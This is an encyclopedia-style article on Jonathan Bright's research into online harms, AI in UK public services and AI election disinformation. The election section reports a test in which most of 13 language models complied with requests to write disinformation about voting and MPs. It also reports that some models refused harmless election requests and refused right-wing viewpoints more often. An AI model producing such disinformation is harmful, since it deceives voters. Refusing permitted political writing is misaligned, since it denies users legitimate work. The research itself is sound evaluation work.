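# Jonathan Bright's research on online harms, AI misinformation and AI in public services

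## Bright's career and his research on online harms up to 2023

Jonathan Bright is a British political scientist who studies how digital technology affects politics and government. Most of his work concerns online harms, including false information, and the use of artificial intelligence (AI) in public services. In December 2020 the University of Oxford gave him the title of associate professor while he was at its Oxford Internet Institute. The institute's announcement, *Oxford academics achieve Associate Professor status* (2020), describes him as a specialist in political participation and computational social science, which uses software to study society through large datasets. He then moved to the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, where he headed the AI for Public Services and Online Safety teams. A 2024 biography from MIT Technology Review also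 lists him as a former editor of the journal *Policy & Internet*. By November 2026 he was affiliated with pattrn.ai, in the UK, according to *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote.

Bright's work on both subjects began at Oxford, where he studied AI in local government and political fragmentation online, the splitting of social media users into camps that talk mainly among themselves. The work on fragmentation led to his Turing research on online harms and later on election disinformation, and the work on local government led to his surveys of public servants. He did very little of this research alone. Florence Enock, a colleague at the Turing, is first author on two of the three surveys described below, and Helen Margetts, the institute's director for public policy, is a co-author on all three.

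### Terms and samples

Bright, Enock and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding engagement with platform safety technology for reducing exposure to online harms*, define online harms as harmful content or activity that people experience online. The term covers both a threat sent to one person and a false claim about vaccines that millions see. Misinformation is false or misleading content of any origin, and disinformation is misinformation that someone spreads to deceive. The Turing surveys cover misinformation in general, which is sensible because people who see a false post rarely know why someone wrote it.

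The later surveys distinguish three kinds of AI. Generative AI, such as ChatGPT, produces text or images on request. Decision-support AI, such as a hospital triage system, helps someone decide by predicting, ranking or recommending. Perceptive AI interprets images or sound, for example by recognising faces at a passport gate.

The Turing teams recruited survey respondents through Qualtrics and Prolific, online services that pay people to answer questionnaires, and matched their samples to the UK population on age, gender and ethnicity. They call the samples nationally representative, which is true of those three traits. Strictly, though, a nationally representative sample is selected at random, so that everyone in the country has a known chance of being in it. People who sign up for paid surveys can differ from the rest of the population in other ways. In one of the surveys, 55% of respondents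 had degree-level qualifications. Esnaashari and colleagues accept that people on Prolific may be more engaged with technology than others, which is a drawback in research about life online.

### What people do to protect themselves

In January 2023 Bright and colleagues asked 1,067 UK adults about seven tools that social media platforms offer their users. Two of the tools change what appears in a feed, and two limit or hide responses to posts. The other three, unfollowing, blocking and reporting, are used after something has gone wrong. About 67% of respondents had seen content they considered harmful, and more than 80% had used at least one tool. The second figure probably overstates how many people use the tools for safety, as the team acknowledges, because people also unfollow accounts that merely bore them. Satisfaction with the tools was generally low.

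The team expected five things to increase use of the tools: concern about harm, past experience of it, digital literacy, being a woman, and left-wing politics. People who had already experienced harm used the tools more, a pattern the team calls "learning the hard way". Digitally skilled people and women were each more likely to use some of the tools. The finding on skill is a problem for the UK's Online Safety Act, which obliges large platforms to provide such tools, because people who struggle to find the right setting get the least protection from them.

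In March 2023, Enock, Bright and colleagues surveyed 1,993 adults about eleven countermeasures to online misinformation (*How do people protect themselves against online misinformation?*, 2024). Between 72% and 81% of respondents felt comfortable with each of four measures that platforms take behind the scenes, such as cutting off the advertising income of false content or banning accounts that spread it. Only 45% had ever seen a fact-check label, and 22% had seen an accuracy prompt, a message that nudges users to think about whether something is true. Few had used the measures that require some effort. Only 3% had taken a media literacy course, 7% had used a self-help resource such as a fact-checking tip line, and 5% had played an inoculation game, which exposes players to weakened versions of manipulative tactics to help them recognise real ones later. The 5% figure seems to overstate uptake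 outside research, since several players said they had come across the game in a Prolific study.

People usually stayed away because they did not expect to learn much. Low take-up matters because most research on these measures tests how well they work on people whom an experimenter has assigned to them. Even a perfect course does very little for the population if only 3% of people take it. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, later reported in its *mis and disinformation report* that 26% of adults had ever used a fact-checking website or tool. That is higher than the earlier 7%, but the question was different, so the gap is poor evidence of growth.

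More people (37%) had reported misinformation to a platform. Only 15% of them were satisfied with what followed, and 62% said that, as far as they knew, nothing had happened.

Enock, Bright and colleagues reported that 94% of people had seen misinformation on social media, but this counts everyone except the 6% who answered "never", including people who were unsure. Only 89% said they had seen it. Neither figure measures how much misinformation there is, because respondents can only report what they took to be false, and people are not very good at judging this. According to Research Live's *Millions ‘unaware’ of internet misinformation*, Ofcom found that 69% of adults were confident they could identify misinformation, while only 22% could assess a genuine post without making a mistake.

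### Similar exposure, unequal fear

The most discussed result of this research comes from a third survey, of 1,992 adults in June 2023. *Understanding gender differences in experiences and concerns surrounding online harms* (Enock, Stevens and colleagues, including Bright, 2024) reports the first findings, and *Gendered Inequalities in Online Harms* (2024) gives the full analysis. Respondents read definitions of 15 harms and, for each one, said whether they had seen it in the past year, how often they had received it themselves, and how much they feared receiving it. The table shows seven of the harms. Trolling means posting to provoke, and cyberflashing means sending someone unwanted sexual images.

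| Harm | Saw it in the past year (women / men) | Received it at least once (women / men) | Fear receiving it (women / men) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misogyny | 53.0% / 48.0% | 13.0% / 5.0% | 48.5% / 13.8% |
| Trolling | 62.3% / 63.4% | 10.9% / 22.4% | 47.2% / 28.5% |
| Hate speech | 56.9% / 62.3% | 10.9% / 15.8% | 42.1% / 25.1% |
| Physical threats | 26.8% / 34.8% | 3.5% / 6.0% | 50.3% / 32.3% |
| Cyberstalking | 11.1% / 11.7% | 3.4% / 1.8% | 53.1% / 34.0% |
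| Cyberflashing | 8.7% / 8.5% | 5.0% / 2.2% | 44% / 21% |
| Image-based sexual abuse | 8.4% / 8.5% | 1.6% / 0.7% | 48.8% / 29.0% |

Women and men see roughly the same amount of online harm, but they receive different kinds. Women receive more sexual harms and stalking, while men receive more trolling, hate speech and physical threats. Yet women are more afraid of all 15 harms, including those that men receive more often. Only 23% of women are comfortable expressing political opinions online, compared with almost 40% of men, and 22% of women are comfortable challenging content they disagree with, compared with 40% of men.

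In *The AI election that wasn't* (2024), an essay on that year's British general election, Margetts restates the first of these figures in the negative, writing that 77% of women are not comfortable expressing political opinions online, far more than among men with similar levels of abuse. "Similar" describes the abuse people saw more accurately than the abuse they received. The 77% should also be given alongside the men's figure, because about 60% of men are uncomfortable too. Horizon's *The impact of online misogyny and sexism on participation and wellbeing* (2026), a university report, quotes the figures for both sexes together, which is better practice.

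Some of the published comparisons sound more dramatic than the data. In the raw data, 48.5% of women and 13.8% of men fear receiving misogyny, so women are about three and a half times as likely to fear it. *Gendered Inequalities in Online Harms* reports that women are 489% more likely because it compares odds (the share who are afraid divided by the share who are not), which differ more than shares do when a feeling is common.

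Women and men reported similar use of the internet and social media, so time online does not explain why women were much more afraid when both saw about the same things. The harms that women receive more often may be more frightening. This is plausible for cyberstalking or image-based abuse, but few women had received either in the past year, so the fear would have to spread mostly through other people's experiences. Women's answers about where their fear came from are consistent with this. More of them named the media (65%), a female friend's experience (37%) or a public figure (35%) than their own experience, which 30% of women and 29% of men chose.

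It is also possible that women's exposure to harm equals men's because women do more to protect themselves. In the survey, more women than men reported using each of the seven safety settings, by margins of 4 to 11 percentage points. For instance, 89% of women had made an account private, compared with 81% of men. Someone who locks their account and keeps quiet about politics gives trolls fewer opportunities. If so, women are trolled less partly because they are cautious, and their lower rate does not show that the caution is needless. But a single survey cannot establish what came first. Fear may lead to precautions, or a bad experience may lead to both.

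Women may also be more willing than men to admit fear, a possibility the study could not rule out. One result suggests this is not the full explanation, because women and men were equally comfortable sharing photos of themselves (23% of each), of friends and family, and of their activities. If women gave more anxious answers in general, a gap should appear there as well. However, the same result is hard to reconcile with the fear explanation, since 54% of women and 40% of men said fear made them less likely to share photos. People's accounts of why they hold back may not be very reliable.

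The first report did not test the link between fear and silence. The full analysis does so with 84 regressions, one for each pairing of 12 fears with seven online activities, holding gender, age and internet use constant. The odds of being comfortable with political speech were 35% lower among people who feared receiving misogyny and 39% lower among those who feared trolling. At the usual 5% threshold, about four of 84 tests would be significant by chance alone, but these two links are far too strong to be explained that way.

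The regressions do not directly show how much of the gap between women and men is due to fear, but a rough calculation is possible. The sexes differ most in their fear of misogyny, by about 35 points. Given how strongly this fear is linked with political speech, a difference of that size would lower women's comfort by around 3 points relative to men's, or 5 on the paper's alternative estimate, which leaves out the most influential respondents. The actual gap is about 17 points. Several fears together could explain more, and a yes-or-no measure of fear does not capture its intensity, but a good part of the gap may still have other causes. The survey has no matching question about speaking up offline, so its results cannot show whether the internet creates women's reluctance or they are already reluctant before going online.

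### Answering abuse instead of removing it

Platforms usually deal with abuse by deleting posts or banning users, and both provoke arguments about free speech. Counterspeech avoids those arguments because people reply to the abuse instead, by challenging the hateful post or publicly supporting its target. *Understanding Counterspeech for Online Harm Mitigation* (Chung, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2023), which Bright co-authored, reviewed 90 papers on the practice from computer science and the social sciences. Counterspeech relies on volunteers to challenge content they disagree with, but in the gender survey 78% of women and 60% of men said they were not comfortable doing this.

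The effect of counterspeech depends on who speaks, how, and to whom. Munger (2017) found that Twitter users who posted racial slurs responded better to a rebuke from someone in their own group who had many followers. Hangartner and colleagues (2021) found that appeals to empathy consistently reduced hate speech, but only slightly. Garland and colleagues (2022), studying German political conversations on Twitter, found that organised groups of counterspeakers could be effective, while individuals acting alone could attract more hate. Factual replies also have mixed effects. Carthy and Sarma (2021) found that correcting the false claims in hateful material left participants more willing to see violence as legitimate, whereas Obermaier and colleagues (2021) found that factual replies supported the victims and kept them from responding with hate. These two findings are compatible if counterspeech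 helps the people under attack more than it changes the attackers. In that case, a campaign that measured only whether attackers changed their minds would miss most of the benefit.

Chung and colleagues also considered whether language models could write the replies, which would spare volunteers time and distress. They were cautious because a model can produce fluent falsehoods or abuse, and a faulty hate speech detector could cause it to target someone who had posted nothing hateful. They recommended using models to give human writers suggested replies. Their literature search ended in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, and they then knew of no study that had tried machine-written counterspeech on real social media users.

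## Generative AI in British public services: the first measurements, 2023 to 2024

In November 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release, a Turing team led by Bright asked British public servants whether they had started using generative AI at work. *Generative AI is already widespread in the Public Sector* (Bright, Enock and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 938 people in the NHS, schools, universities, social care and the emergency services. Very little was known about this at the time. A survey of Canada's federal public service had put the use of generative AI at 11%, and a report from England's Department for Education had described how teachers used such tools but not how many did.

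### Who was using it

Of the 938 respondents, 22% used generative AI at work, compared with 10% for decision-support AI and 9% for perceptive AI. Generative AI use was highest among staff in universities (36%), followed by schools (just over 30%), the NHS (17%), the emergency services (12%) and social care (11%). Men were about 50% more likely to use it than women, and people under 30 were about three times as likely as people over 60. Years in the job made no difference once the team took age into account. Almost 60% of those who used it did so daily or weekly. Most named ChatGPT (63%), followed by Google's Bard (5%). They used generative AI to draft emails, write up reports, prepare lesson materials and get help with code.

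The respondents came from Prolific, whose members are probably quicker to try a chatbot than the average nurse or social worker. The team also knew which service people worked in but not their jobs, so a respondent from a school might teach or run the computers. The true share across these services was therefore probably below 22%. The differences between professions are more reliable, provided that Prolific attracts the same sort of person from hospitals as from universities.

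Generative AI's lead over other kinds of AI may also be smaller than it looks, because people could only report the systems they recognised as AI. Anyone who opens ChatGPT knows that they are using it, but a nurse may not know that the hospital's triage software contains a predictive model.

### Adoption from below

Bright and colleagues were at least as interested in how the technology had arrived. Government technology normally comes from the top, with a central body that defines a problem, buys a system and has staff use it. This approach had not done much for efficiency. The team cites official figures showing that public service productivity grew by 0.2% a year between 1997 and 2019. Generative AI instead spreads through what the team calls bottom-up adoption, in which anyone with an internet connection can start using it before their employer has a plan.

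Its first advantage is speed, since nobody has to wait for a procurement contract. Workers also choose which tasks to hand over to AI. Earlier research on "street-level bureaucrats", the officials who deal directly with the public, had found that they value this kind of discretion and that it can benefit the people they serve. Bright and colleagues suggest that the freedom to adapt the tool may explain why respondents were so positive. More than 75% were optimistic about what AI would do for public services, and only 16% worried that it would eventually replace them, although 25% did in universities.

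The drawback is that workers use generative AI unevenly and without clear rules. Two colleagues may handle similar cases differently because one of them uses a chatbot, which is awkward for public bodies with a duty to treat people equally. Workers also have to judge for themselves what they can safely paste into a chatbot. Only 32% agreed that their workplace had clear guidance and 53% said they understood who was accountable for what the systems produced, but 61% trusted the output.

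The paper's abstract gives the 32% as a share of respondents, but the team put the question only to the 209 people who used generative AI, so about 67 people agreed. The rest include people who answered "neither agree nor disagree" or "I don't know", and some of them may have had guidance they had never looked at. The government had published advice for civil servants in 2023, and departments had followed with their own, including advice for education.

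The evidence for bottom-up adoption is also incomplete, because the team did not ask who had supplied the tools. It inferred that workers had found them on their own, a reasonable guess given that most users named a free consumer product that was one year old. Esnaashari and colleagues' later ten-country survey asked directly about adoption by employers.

In the 2023 survey, NHS staff estimated that bureaucracy took up almost 50% of their time and thought AI could bring this below 30%. Twenty percentage points is one day of a five-day week, and Bright and colleagues remark that such a saving would make a powerful case for a four-day week. But staff were estimating the saving, and nobody measured it. Respondents used a slider to estimate how much of their week went on administration, and those who believed AI could reduce it used a second slider to guess by how much. People who answered "no"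 or "not sure" when asked whether AI could reduce it never saw the second slider, so the average estimated saving depends on how the team counted them.

Of the NHS respondents, 83% did not use generative AI, so most of their guesses about how much time it could save came from people with no experience of it at work. Across all the professions, users expected to save about two hours a week more than non-users did. Bright and colleagues take this as a sign that users can see the benefit, but people who expect a lot from AI may just as well be more likely to try it. More than 80% of AI users in social care said it made them more productive, but only about 18 of the social care respondents used generative AI.

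### Counting a billion transactions

In March 2024 the Turing team published *AI for bureaucratic productivity* (Straub, Hashem and colleagues, 2024) to find out how much work there is for AI to do, which asking workers about AI does not show. The paper counted the transactions between central government and the public and estimated how many of them would suit automation. Bright was one of the two corresponding authors and, with John Francis, built the model that filled gaps in the data.

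The government had no official list of its services, so the team used an unofficial one maintained by civil servants. It contained 377 services from 57 organisations and left out local government, the police and the NHS. The team took transaction numbers mainly from records that the government had stopped publishing in 2017. They could match only 118 services to a figure, partly because services come and go quickly. Many of the 377 had appeared with the pandemic or Brexit. For the rest, the team estimated the number of transactions from the type of service and the number of visits to its web page. Straub and colleagues recommended that governments automate general procedures, because a particular service may not exist in a few years.

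The total came to about 965 million transactions a year, though the median service handled only about 44,000. More than 600 million of the total were checks on whether a vehicle is taxed, a number inflated by automatic number plate cameras and insurers. These checks require no official decision, so there is little left to automate. The team therefore concentrated on decision-based services, such as issuing passports.

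| Services | Number | Transactions a year |
|---|---|---|
| All central government services on the list | 377 | 965 million |
| Decision-based services | 201 | 143 million |
| Decision-based services with at least 75% routine tasks | 149 | about 120 million |

The researchers then inferred what officials do in each of the 201 services by reading its web page and instructions to applicants and following the application through. They described this work using an international catalogue of 193 tasks, assigning an average of about seven to each service. Filing documents and checking that information was accurate were among the most common. Each task counted as routine or non-routine, a distinction from the economists Autor, Levy and Murnane, who argued in 2003 that computers most easily take over work that follows explicit rules.

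From these labels the team calculated an index called the Automatability of Service Tasks, or AST. It subtracts the number of non-routine tasks from the number of routine ones and divides the result by the total. Take a service with seven tasks, six of them routine:

(6 − 1) / 7 = 0.71

This first version of the index runs from −1 to 1. Adding 1 and dividing by 2 rescales it to run from 0 to 1 and gives 0.86, or six divided by seven. The rescaled index is therefore the share of tasks that are routine.

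Straub and colleagues followed earlier work in labour economics and classed services scoring 0.75 or more as highly automatable. Of the 201 services, 149 reached that threshold, and they accounted for 84% of the 143 million transactions. All the services run by the two driving agencies reached it. Benefits, childcare and national security were among the least automatable topics, and appeals against visa decisions also scored low.

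Each service has so few tasks that labelling one differently can change whether it passes, even if the service handles millions of transactions. A service with seven tasks passes if six are routine, scoring 0.86, but fails if only five are, scoring 0.71. The team did this work at a desk, without the officials who run the services, and acknowledges that it may have got some tasks wrong. It also had no data on how long each task takes, so it weighted them all equally, and filing a form counts as much as deciding whether the applicant is eligible.

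### What one minute is worth

Straub and colleagues illustrated the potential saving by supposing that AI saved an average of one minute on each highly automatable transaction. These made up 84% of the 143 million transactions, or about 120 million, so the saving would be 2 million hours. For a full-time employee, working 36.4 hours a week for 46.5 weeks a year comes to about 1,690 hours, so the saving equals roughly 1,200 working years. (The paper's abstract attaches the 1,200 years to all 143 million transactions, which would give about 1,400.) Bright gave a lower estimate of "hundreds of thousands of hours" in comments in Computer Weekly's *Turing Institute*.

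The one-minute saving is an assumption, and the true figure could be lower, even though "just one minute" sounds like a safe minimum. If a computer already handles most licence renewals from start to finish, for instance, AI saves officials no time on those. Straub and colleagues state that they had no measure of existing automation. This is a particular problem for the highest-scoring services, because governments have been computerising rule-bound, high-volume work for decades.

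The organisations behind the highly automatable services employed about 75,500 administrative officers and assistants in 2021, according to the paper's incomplete count. A saving of 1,200 working years is about 1.6% of that workforce, which is not obviously "huge", as the paper calls it. AI would have to save several minutes per transaction for the effect to be dramatic.

The transaction counts are also less reliable than they first appear. The team notes that errors in its model can have little effect because 866 million of the 965 million transactions come from actual records. But most of those 866 million are vehicle tax checks, which the analysis of decision-based services excludes. In principle, up to 99 million of the remaining 143 million could be estimates, and many of the recorded figures were at least six years old. The counts also omit some work because the team included only new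 applications. For Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, it counted about 444,000 new claims a year but none of the work on nearly 1.4 million existing claims.

### Routine work and generative AI

I would be a mistake to read the AST index as a measure of what AI can do.

The score measures how rule-bound a service is. The 2003 theory described ordinary software, which needs explicit rules, so a service with a high score may not need AI. Generative AI can also help with work the theory treats as non-routine, such as drafting a reply to an unusual request, so a low score does not rule out using it.

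Straub and colleagues recognised this and separately rated 20 high-volume services that had fallen below the 0.75 threshold. They judged how far generative AI could help officials manage cases, respond to the public and keep records. Fourteen services, including applications for benefits and visas, had medium potential. Only one, registering a landlord's exemption from minimum energy efficiency rules, had high potential. These ratings were again judgements, and nobody tested a model on real applications. They also reflect the AI of early 2024, and current models would presumably be rated higher. The scale does not distinguish between helping an official and replacing one, which matters a great deal for visa decisions.

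Bright thought AI would mostly assist staff. In Futurescot's *Public acceptance paves way for the digital revolution*, he called repetitive bureaucratic tasks "the big opportunity area" and said that AI might "perhaps to some extent" replace some of this work, freeing up time for other activities. Some coverage was bolder, such as Think Digital Partners' *Most government services could be automated with AI* (2024). The 149 services that passed the threshold make up most of the decision-based services but only 40% of the full list, and passing meant that their tasks were largely routine, not that AI could run them. Jon Richards of the public service union Unison told Computer Weekly that AI might free staff for public-facing work, but that employers should not see it as a way to make more cuts. The transaction study cannot settle that disagreement, because the time saved could be used either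 to serve the public or to cut budgets.

### From tasks to time

Hashem, Bright and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the Potential*, addressed two of these weaknesses by using data on working time and by scoring activities for generative AI directly. The data came from a pilot survey that the Office for National Statistics ran in early 2024, in which public sector workers kept online diaries of what they did. The team scored each of 91 work activities from 0 to 1, considering how complex it was, how much it depended on personal contact and how much errors would matter, and then combined the scores to compare sectors and roles (Werner, 2025, *Report Finds Generative AI Could Support 41% of Public Sector Work*).

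*Mapping the Potential* found that about 41% of public sector time was spent on activities that generative AI could support. The share was 49% in education and 33% in healthcare, and 38% for frontline workers and 46% for others. The report urges caution where a decision affects someone's liberty or wellbeing, or where the work involves sensitive information. It did not assess the cost of adoption.

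The time AI could support differs from the time it would save, because someone still has to write the prompt and check the answer. The UK government's *Landmark government trial shows AI could save civil servants nearly 2 weeks*, a press release from June 2025, blurs this difference. It reports the 41% of time as 41% of "tasks" and adds that AI could cut the effort civil servants spend on email by over 70%.

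In a three-month trial described in the same press release, 20,000 civil servants used generative AI such as Microsoft's Copilot assistant and reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. That is about 6% of a working day, far below both the 41% and the full day a week that NHS staff had hoped for in 2023. The civil servants estimated their own savings, so even the 6% is uncertain. The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research institute, has since criticised AI productivity research for relying on task automation models and self-reported surveys, according to Digital Watch's *AI productivity claims need stronger scrutiny according to Ada Lovelace Institute’s findings*. The criticism applies to all three Turing studies. A firmer estimate would require timing staff on the same work with and without the tool, and counting the minutes they spend correcting its mistakes.

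## Deepfakes and election disinformation: the studies of 2024

Britain held a general election in July 2024, and that year Bright worked on three studies of how AI might affect elections and public debate. One tested whether language models would write disinformation and whether readers could spot it. Another measured how well AI-written messages persuade. The third surveyed the public about deepfakes, which are images, videos or recordings made or altered with AI to show something that did not happen.

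Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, use a framework from earlier AI safety research that separates what a model can produce from how people respond to it and how it affects society. The distinction matters because a model might write excellent propaganda that nobody reads, while a crude fake might spread widely because people find it funny.

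### What the models would write

During the 2016 American election, a Russian organisation called the Internet Research Agency had 400 people producing almost 1,000 items of propaganda a week at its peak. Work on this scale is expensive, and foreign writers often struggle to sound local. Cheaper operations post the same message from many accounts, which is easy to notice. Language models could let such operations cheaply produce varied messages that sound local.

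Williams and colleagues built DisElect, a test of whether models would comply with malicious requests, using 2,200 such requests and 50 harmless ones. Bright helped to design the study and obtain its funding. Half of the malicious requests concerned false information about voting, and the other half claims about Members of Parliament. The requests covered four steps of a campaign: writing a news story, creating social media accounts, posting about the story and replying in agreement. The team put the requests to 13 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to Llama 3 (April 2024), and used GPT-3.5 Turbo to sort the answers into compliance, refusal, evasion and incoherent text.

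Only three models (Llama 2, Gemma and Gemini 1.0 Pro) refused more than 10% of the requests in any category. Together, the 13 models refused 12.4% of requests about MPs and 6.8% of those about voting. The oldest models were less useful for propaganda mainly because they wrote badly. The five earliest produced 83.5% of all evasive or incoherent answers.

These low refusal rates are less damning than they sound because, as Williams and colleagues accept, much of the requested material looks innocent. Of the 2,200 "malicious" requests, 200 asked only for a short social media biography of an imaginary left-wing or right-wing resident of a British town. Many others asked for a complaint about a piece of news, and a model cannot reliably detect that the news is false. Williams and colleagues do not argue that models should refuse all such requests. The deception lies in the campaign as a whole,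 but a model receives one request at a time. They therefore doubt that safety training alone can solve the problem, and point to AI companies and social media platforms, which can look for patterns of misuse across many requests or accounts.

Refusing more often also has drawbacks. All three models that refused in significant numbers were much more likely to refuse when asked to write as a right-wing person than as a left-wing one. They also refused more often when the target was a woman or a Labour MP. The team warns that people may lose trust in models that will not write from certain political viewpoints.

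Models that refused malicious requests generally refused some of the harmless ones too, which suggests that they were reacting to the subject of elections. Gemini 1.0 Pro was an exception. It was among the three models that refused most often, yet it refused none of the harmless requests, so a model can be cautious without blocking innocent questions.

Williams and colleagues estimate that a propagandist would pay about $4,500 a month to buy ten articles a day from a commercial content service, compared with 30 cents to generate them with Gemini. But the saving applies only to the writing, and the propagandist still needs accounts that platforms do not delete and, above all, an audience.

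### Whether readers could tell

The team then ran three experiments, each with 780 people, to measure what it called humanness, the share of judgements in which people labelled an AI-written item as human-written. Each participant saw 60 items from one model mixed with 60 written by another group of researchers, and labelled each as human or AI. Two experiments used a false story about an MP, told from a left-wing perspective in one and a right-wing perspective in the other. The third, whose participants all lived in London, used a false claim that the date of a local election had changed.

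Nine of the 13 models scored above 50%. Llama 3 scored highest, at 62%, followed by Gemini 1.0 Pro at 59%. Gender and education made no significant difference to how often people were fooled.

The share of a model's texts that people labelled as human has to be compared with the share for human-written texts. If people labelled 80% of the human-written texts as human and only 55% of a model's, they could still tell the two apart to some extent, even though the model scored above 50%. The comparison makes the result more striking, because people labelled Llama 3's and Gemini's texts as human more often than they did the human-written texts.

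The more often a model's items passed as human, the less often the human-written items did (a correlation of −0.92). Williams and colleagues see this as a possible sign that convincing AI text will make people doubt genuine writing. They acknowledge that the experiment's design explains part of the correlation. Participants probably expected about half of the items to be AI-written, so anyone who mistook an AI item for a human one would tend to label a human item as AI to compensate. The human texts were also imitations that researchers wrote for the experiment, and posts by real voters might have passed as human more often.

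The models did worst on the London story. Average humanness there was 44%, compared with 53% and 48% for the stories about an MP, and neither Llama 3 nor Gemini beat the human writers. According to the paper's abstract, models can produce high-quality disinformation "even in hyperlocalised scenarios". That is fair for the best models, but local detail was still a weakness overall. Newer models may not share this weakness, since all 13 models tested are now old and humanness rose strongly with newer releases. Participants were also told to look for AI, which few people do while scrolling through a feed.

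### Whether the messages persuade

A fake account has to look human to help create the impression of a crowd. But looking human does not make it persuasive, because a reader can believe that a neighbour wrote a post and still think it is nonsense. The humanness experiments did not measure whether anyone's opinion changed.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) measured how much messages written by language models change political opinions in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*. Bright was the fifth of its six authors. In April and May 2024, the team asked 25,982 American adults for their view on one of ten policy issues. Before answering, some read a message of roughly 150 to 250 words by one of 24 language models, some read one by human researchers, and a control group read nothing. A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 percentage points.

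Larger models were more persuasive, but with diminishing returns. The effect grew by 1.26 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of a model's size, measured by its number of parameters (the adjustable values a model learns in training). Making a model ten times larger therefore adds the same amount wherever one starts:

1.26 × ln(10) ≈ 2.9 points

Going from 7 billion parameters to 70 billion adds 2.9 points, and adding another 2.9 requires a model with 700 billion. Each gain is half the average effect, so the trend alone does not clearly support the paper's statement that the leading models were "barely more persuasive" than much smaller ones. The direct comparisons support it better. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, the most advanced models in the study, were not significantly more persuasive than a model with 7 billion parameters, and no model was significantly more persuasive than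 the human writers.

The team's explanation was that small models often wrote incoherently or strayed off topic. Once the analysis accounted for this, size no longer made a significant difference. The leading models already wrote coherently and stayed on topic every time, so they could not improve in that respect. Hackenburg and colleagues concluded that persuasiveness was close to a ceiling, at least for single messages from models not trained to persuade. The journal version, *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025), includes the single-message limit in its title.

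In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 AI models. Margetts was a co-author, but Bright was not. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than a single written message with one model and 52% more with another. Additional training for persuasion raised the effect by up to 51%, and the most effective instructions to the model raised it by 27%. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people had feared most, added less than one percentage point.

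The most effective instruction was to supply facts and evidence, and models that made more factual claims were more persuasive. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

Later studies compared AI conversations with real campaigning. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that chatbots raised support for a pro-immigration policy by about 20 points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. The video lasted at most a minute, while the typical chat had seven turns, so the extra time and attention may explain some of the difference. The researchers also found that instructions to use information made Claude more persuasive but OpenAI's GPT models less so, which means the 2025 method does not work for every model.

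Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, gave AI a harder test, against human persuaders who included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI still moved opinion 4.6 points more than they did, and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers.

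The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had since received coaching. Whether the claims were true mattered little, because participants largely could not tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. Research cited in the paper also found that labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

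In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and giving people information about the issue was the least effective of eight strategies for getting them to sign. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. This suggests that AI is at least as useful to campaigns for mobilising supporters as for converting opponents.

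The 2024 finding on model size holds up reasonably well. In the 2025 conversations, a tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added only about 1.6 points. Judging by that study's figures, a single message also moved opinion by about 7 points whether it came from GPT-4o or from GPT-4.5, a model thought to be considerably larger. But the 2024 study is no longer a reason to expect AI persuasion as a whole to level off near human ability, because AI is already more persuasive than the experts in conversation.

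How much this matters in an election depends on timing and reach. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of a conversation in the last week of a campaign would have much less time to fade before the vote. Campaigns would find reach harder, because the study's participants were paid and typically talked for 14 minutes, longer than most voters would give a political chatbot.

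### What the public saw and feared

In the weeks before the British election, Bright and three co-authors surveyed 1,403 UK adults for *Behind the Deepfake* (Sippy, Enock and colleagues, 2024). They recruited participants through Prolific, using the same matching as in the earlier Turing surveys, and asked them which kinds of deepfake they had personally encountered.

| Kind of deepfake | Share who had encountered it |
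|---|---|
| Celebrities and other entertainment figures | 50.2% |
| Made for entertainment or education | 49.3% |
| Politicians | 34.1% |
| Pornographic, made without consent | 18.8% |
| Other potentially harmful, such as health misinformation | 15.8% |
| Fraud using a false identity | 9.0% |

According to the paper's abstract, an average of 15% of people had seen harmful deepfakes. This is the average of the last three rows. The share who had seen at least one of those kinds must be higher, since 18.8% had seen pornographic deepfakes. All the figures depend on people recognising the deepfakes they saw, and only 17.4% were confident that they could.

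To check for false memories of political deepfakes, the team asked about six that had circulated in Britain, such as a fake recording of Keir Starmer swearing at his staff, and five it had invented. On average, 9.1% of respondents said they had come across each real one, and 3.5% said so of each invented one. Subtracting the false memories leaves about 5.7%. The paper describes this as the share of people exposed to political deepfakes, but it is an average per deepfake, so more people may have seen at least one of the six. The average could also be too high, because the real deepfakes had been in the news and some people may have remembered the coverage rather than the fake itself.

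About 8% of respondents had made a deepfake. The question included swapping faces in a photo for fun, so this figure does not measure how many people set out to deceive.

Concern was far more common than exposure. Among respondents, 90.4% were somewhat or very concerned about the spread of deepfakes, and 87.4% about their effect on elections. The figures do not measure how strongly people felt or how this concern ranked against their other worries. One of the consequences listed was child sexual abuse material, and few people would tell a survey that they were unconcerned about that. As in the earlier survey of gender and online harms, women were more afraid than men of becoming targets.

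Although 92.1% of respondents worried that deepfakes would cause general distrust, about 70% still trusted online audio and video at least somewhat. Respondents may have been more worried about other people's trust than about their own.

### What happened in the elections

Sam Stockwell and colleagues at the Turing's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security, a separate group from Bright's, identified 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes during the British general election and 11 in the French and European elections combined, according to Biometric Update's *Turing research discounts deepfake influence on elections as govts ramp up regulation*. They found no evidence that AI had changed the result of any of these elections.

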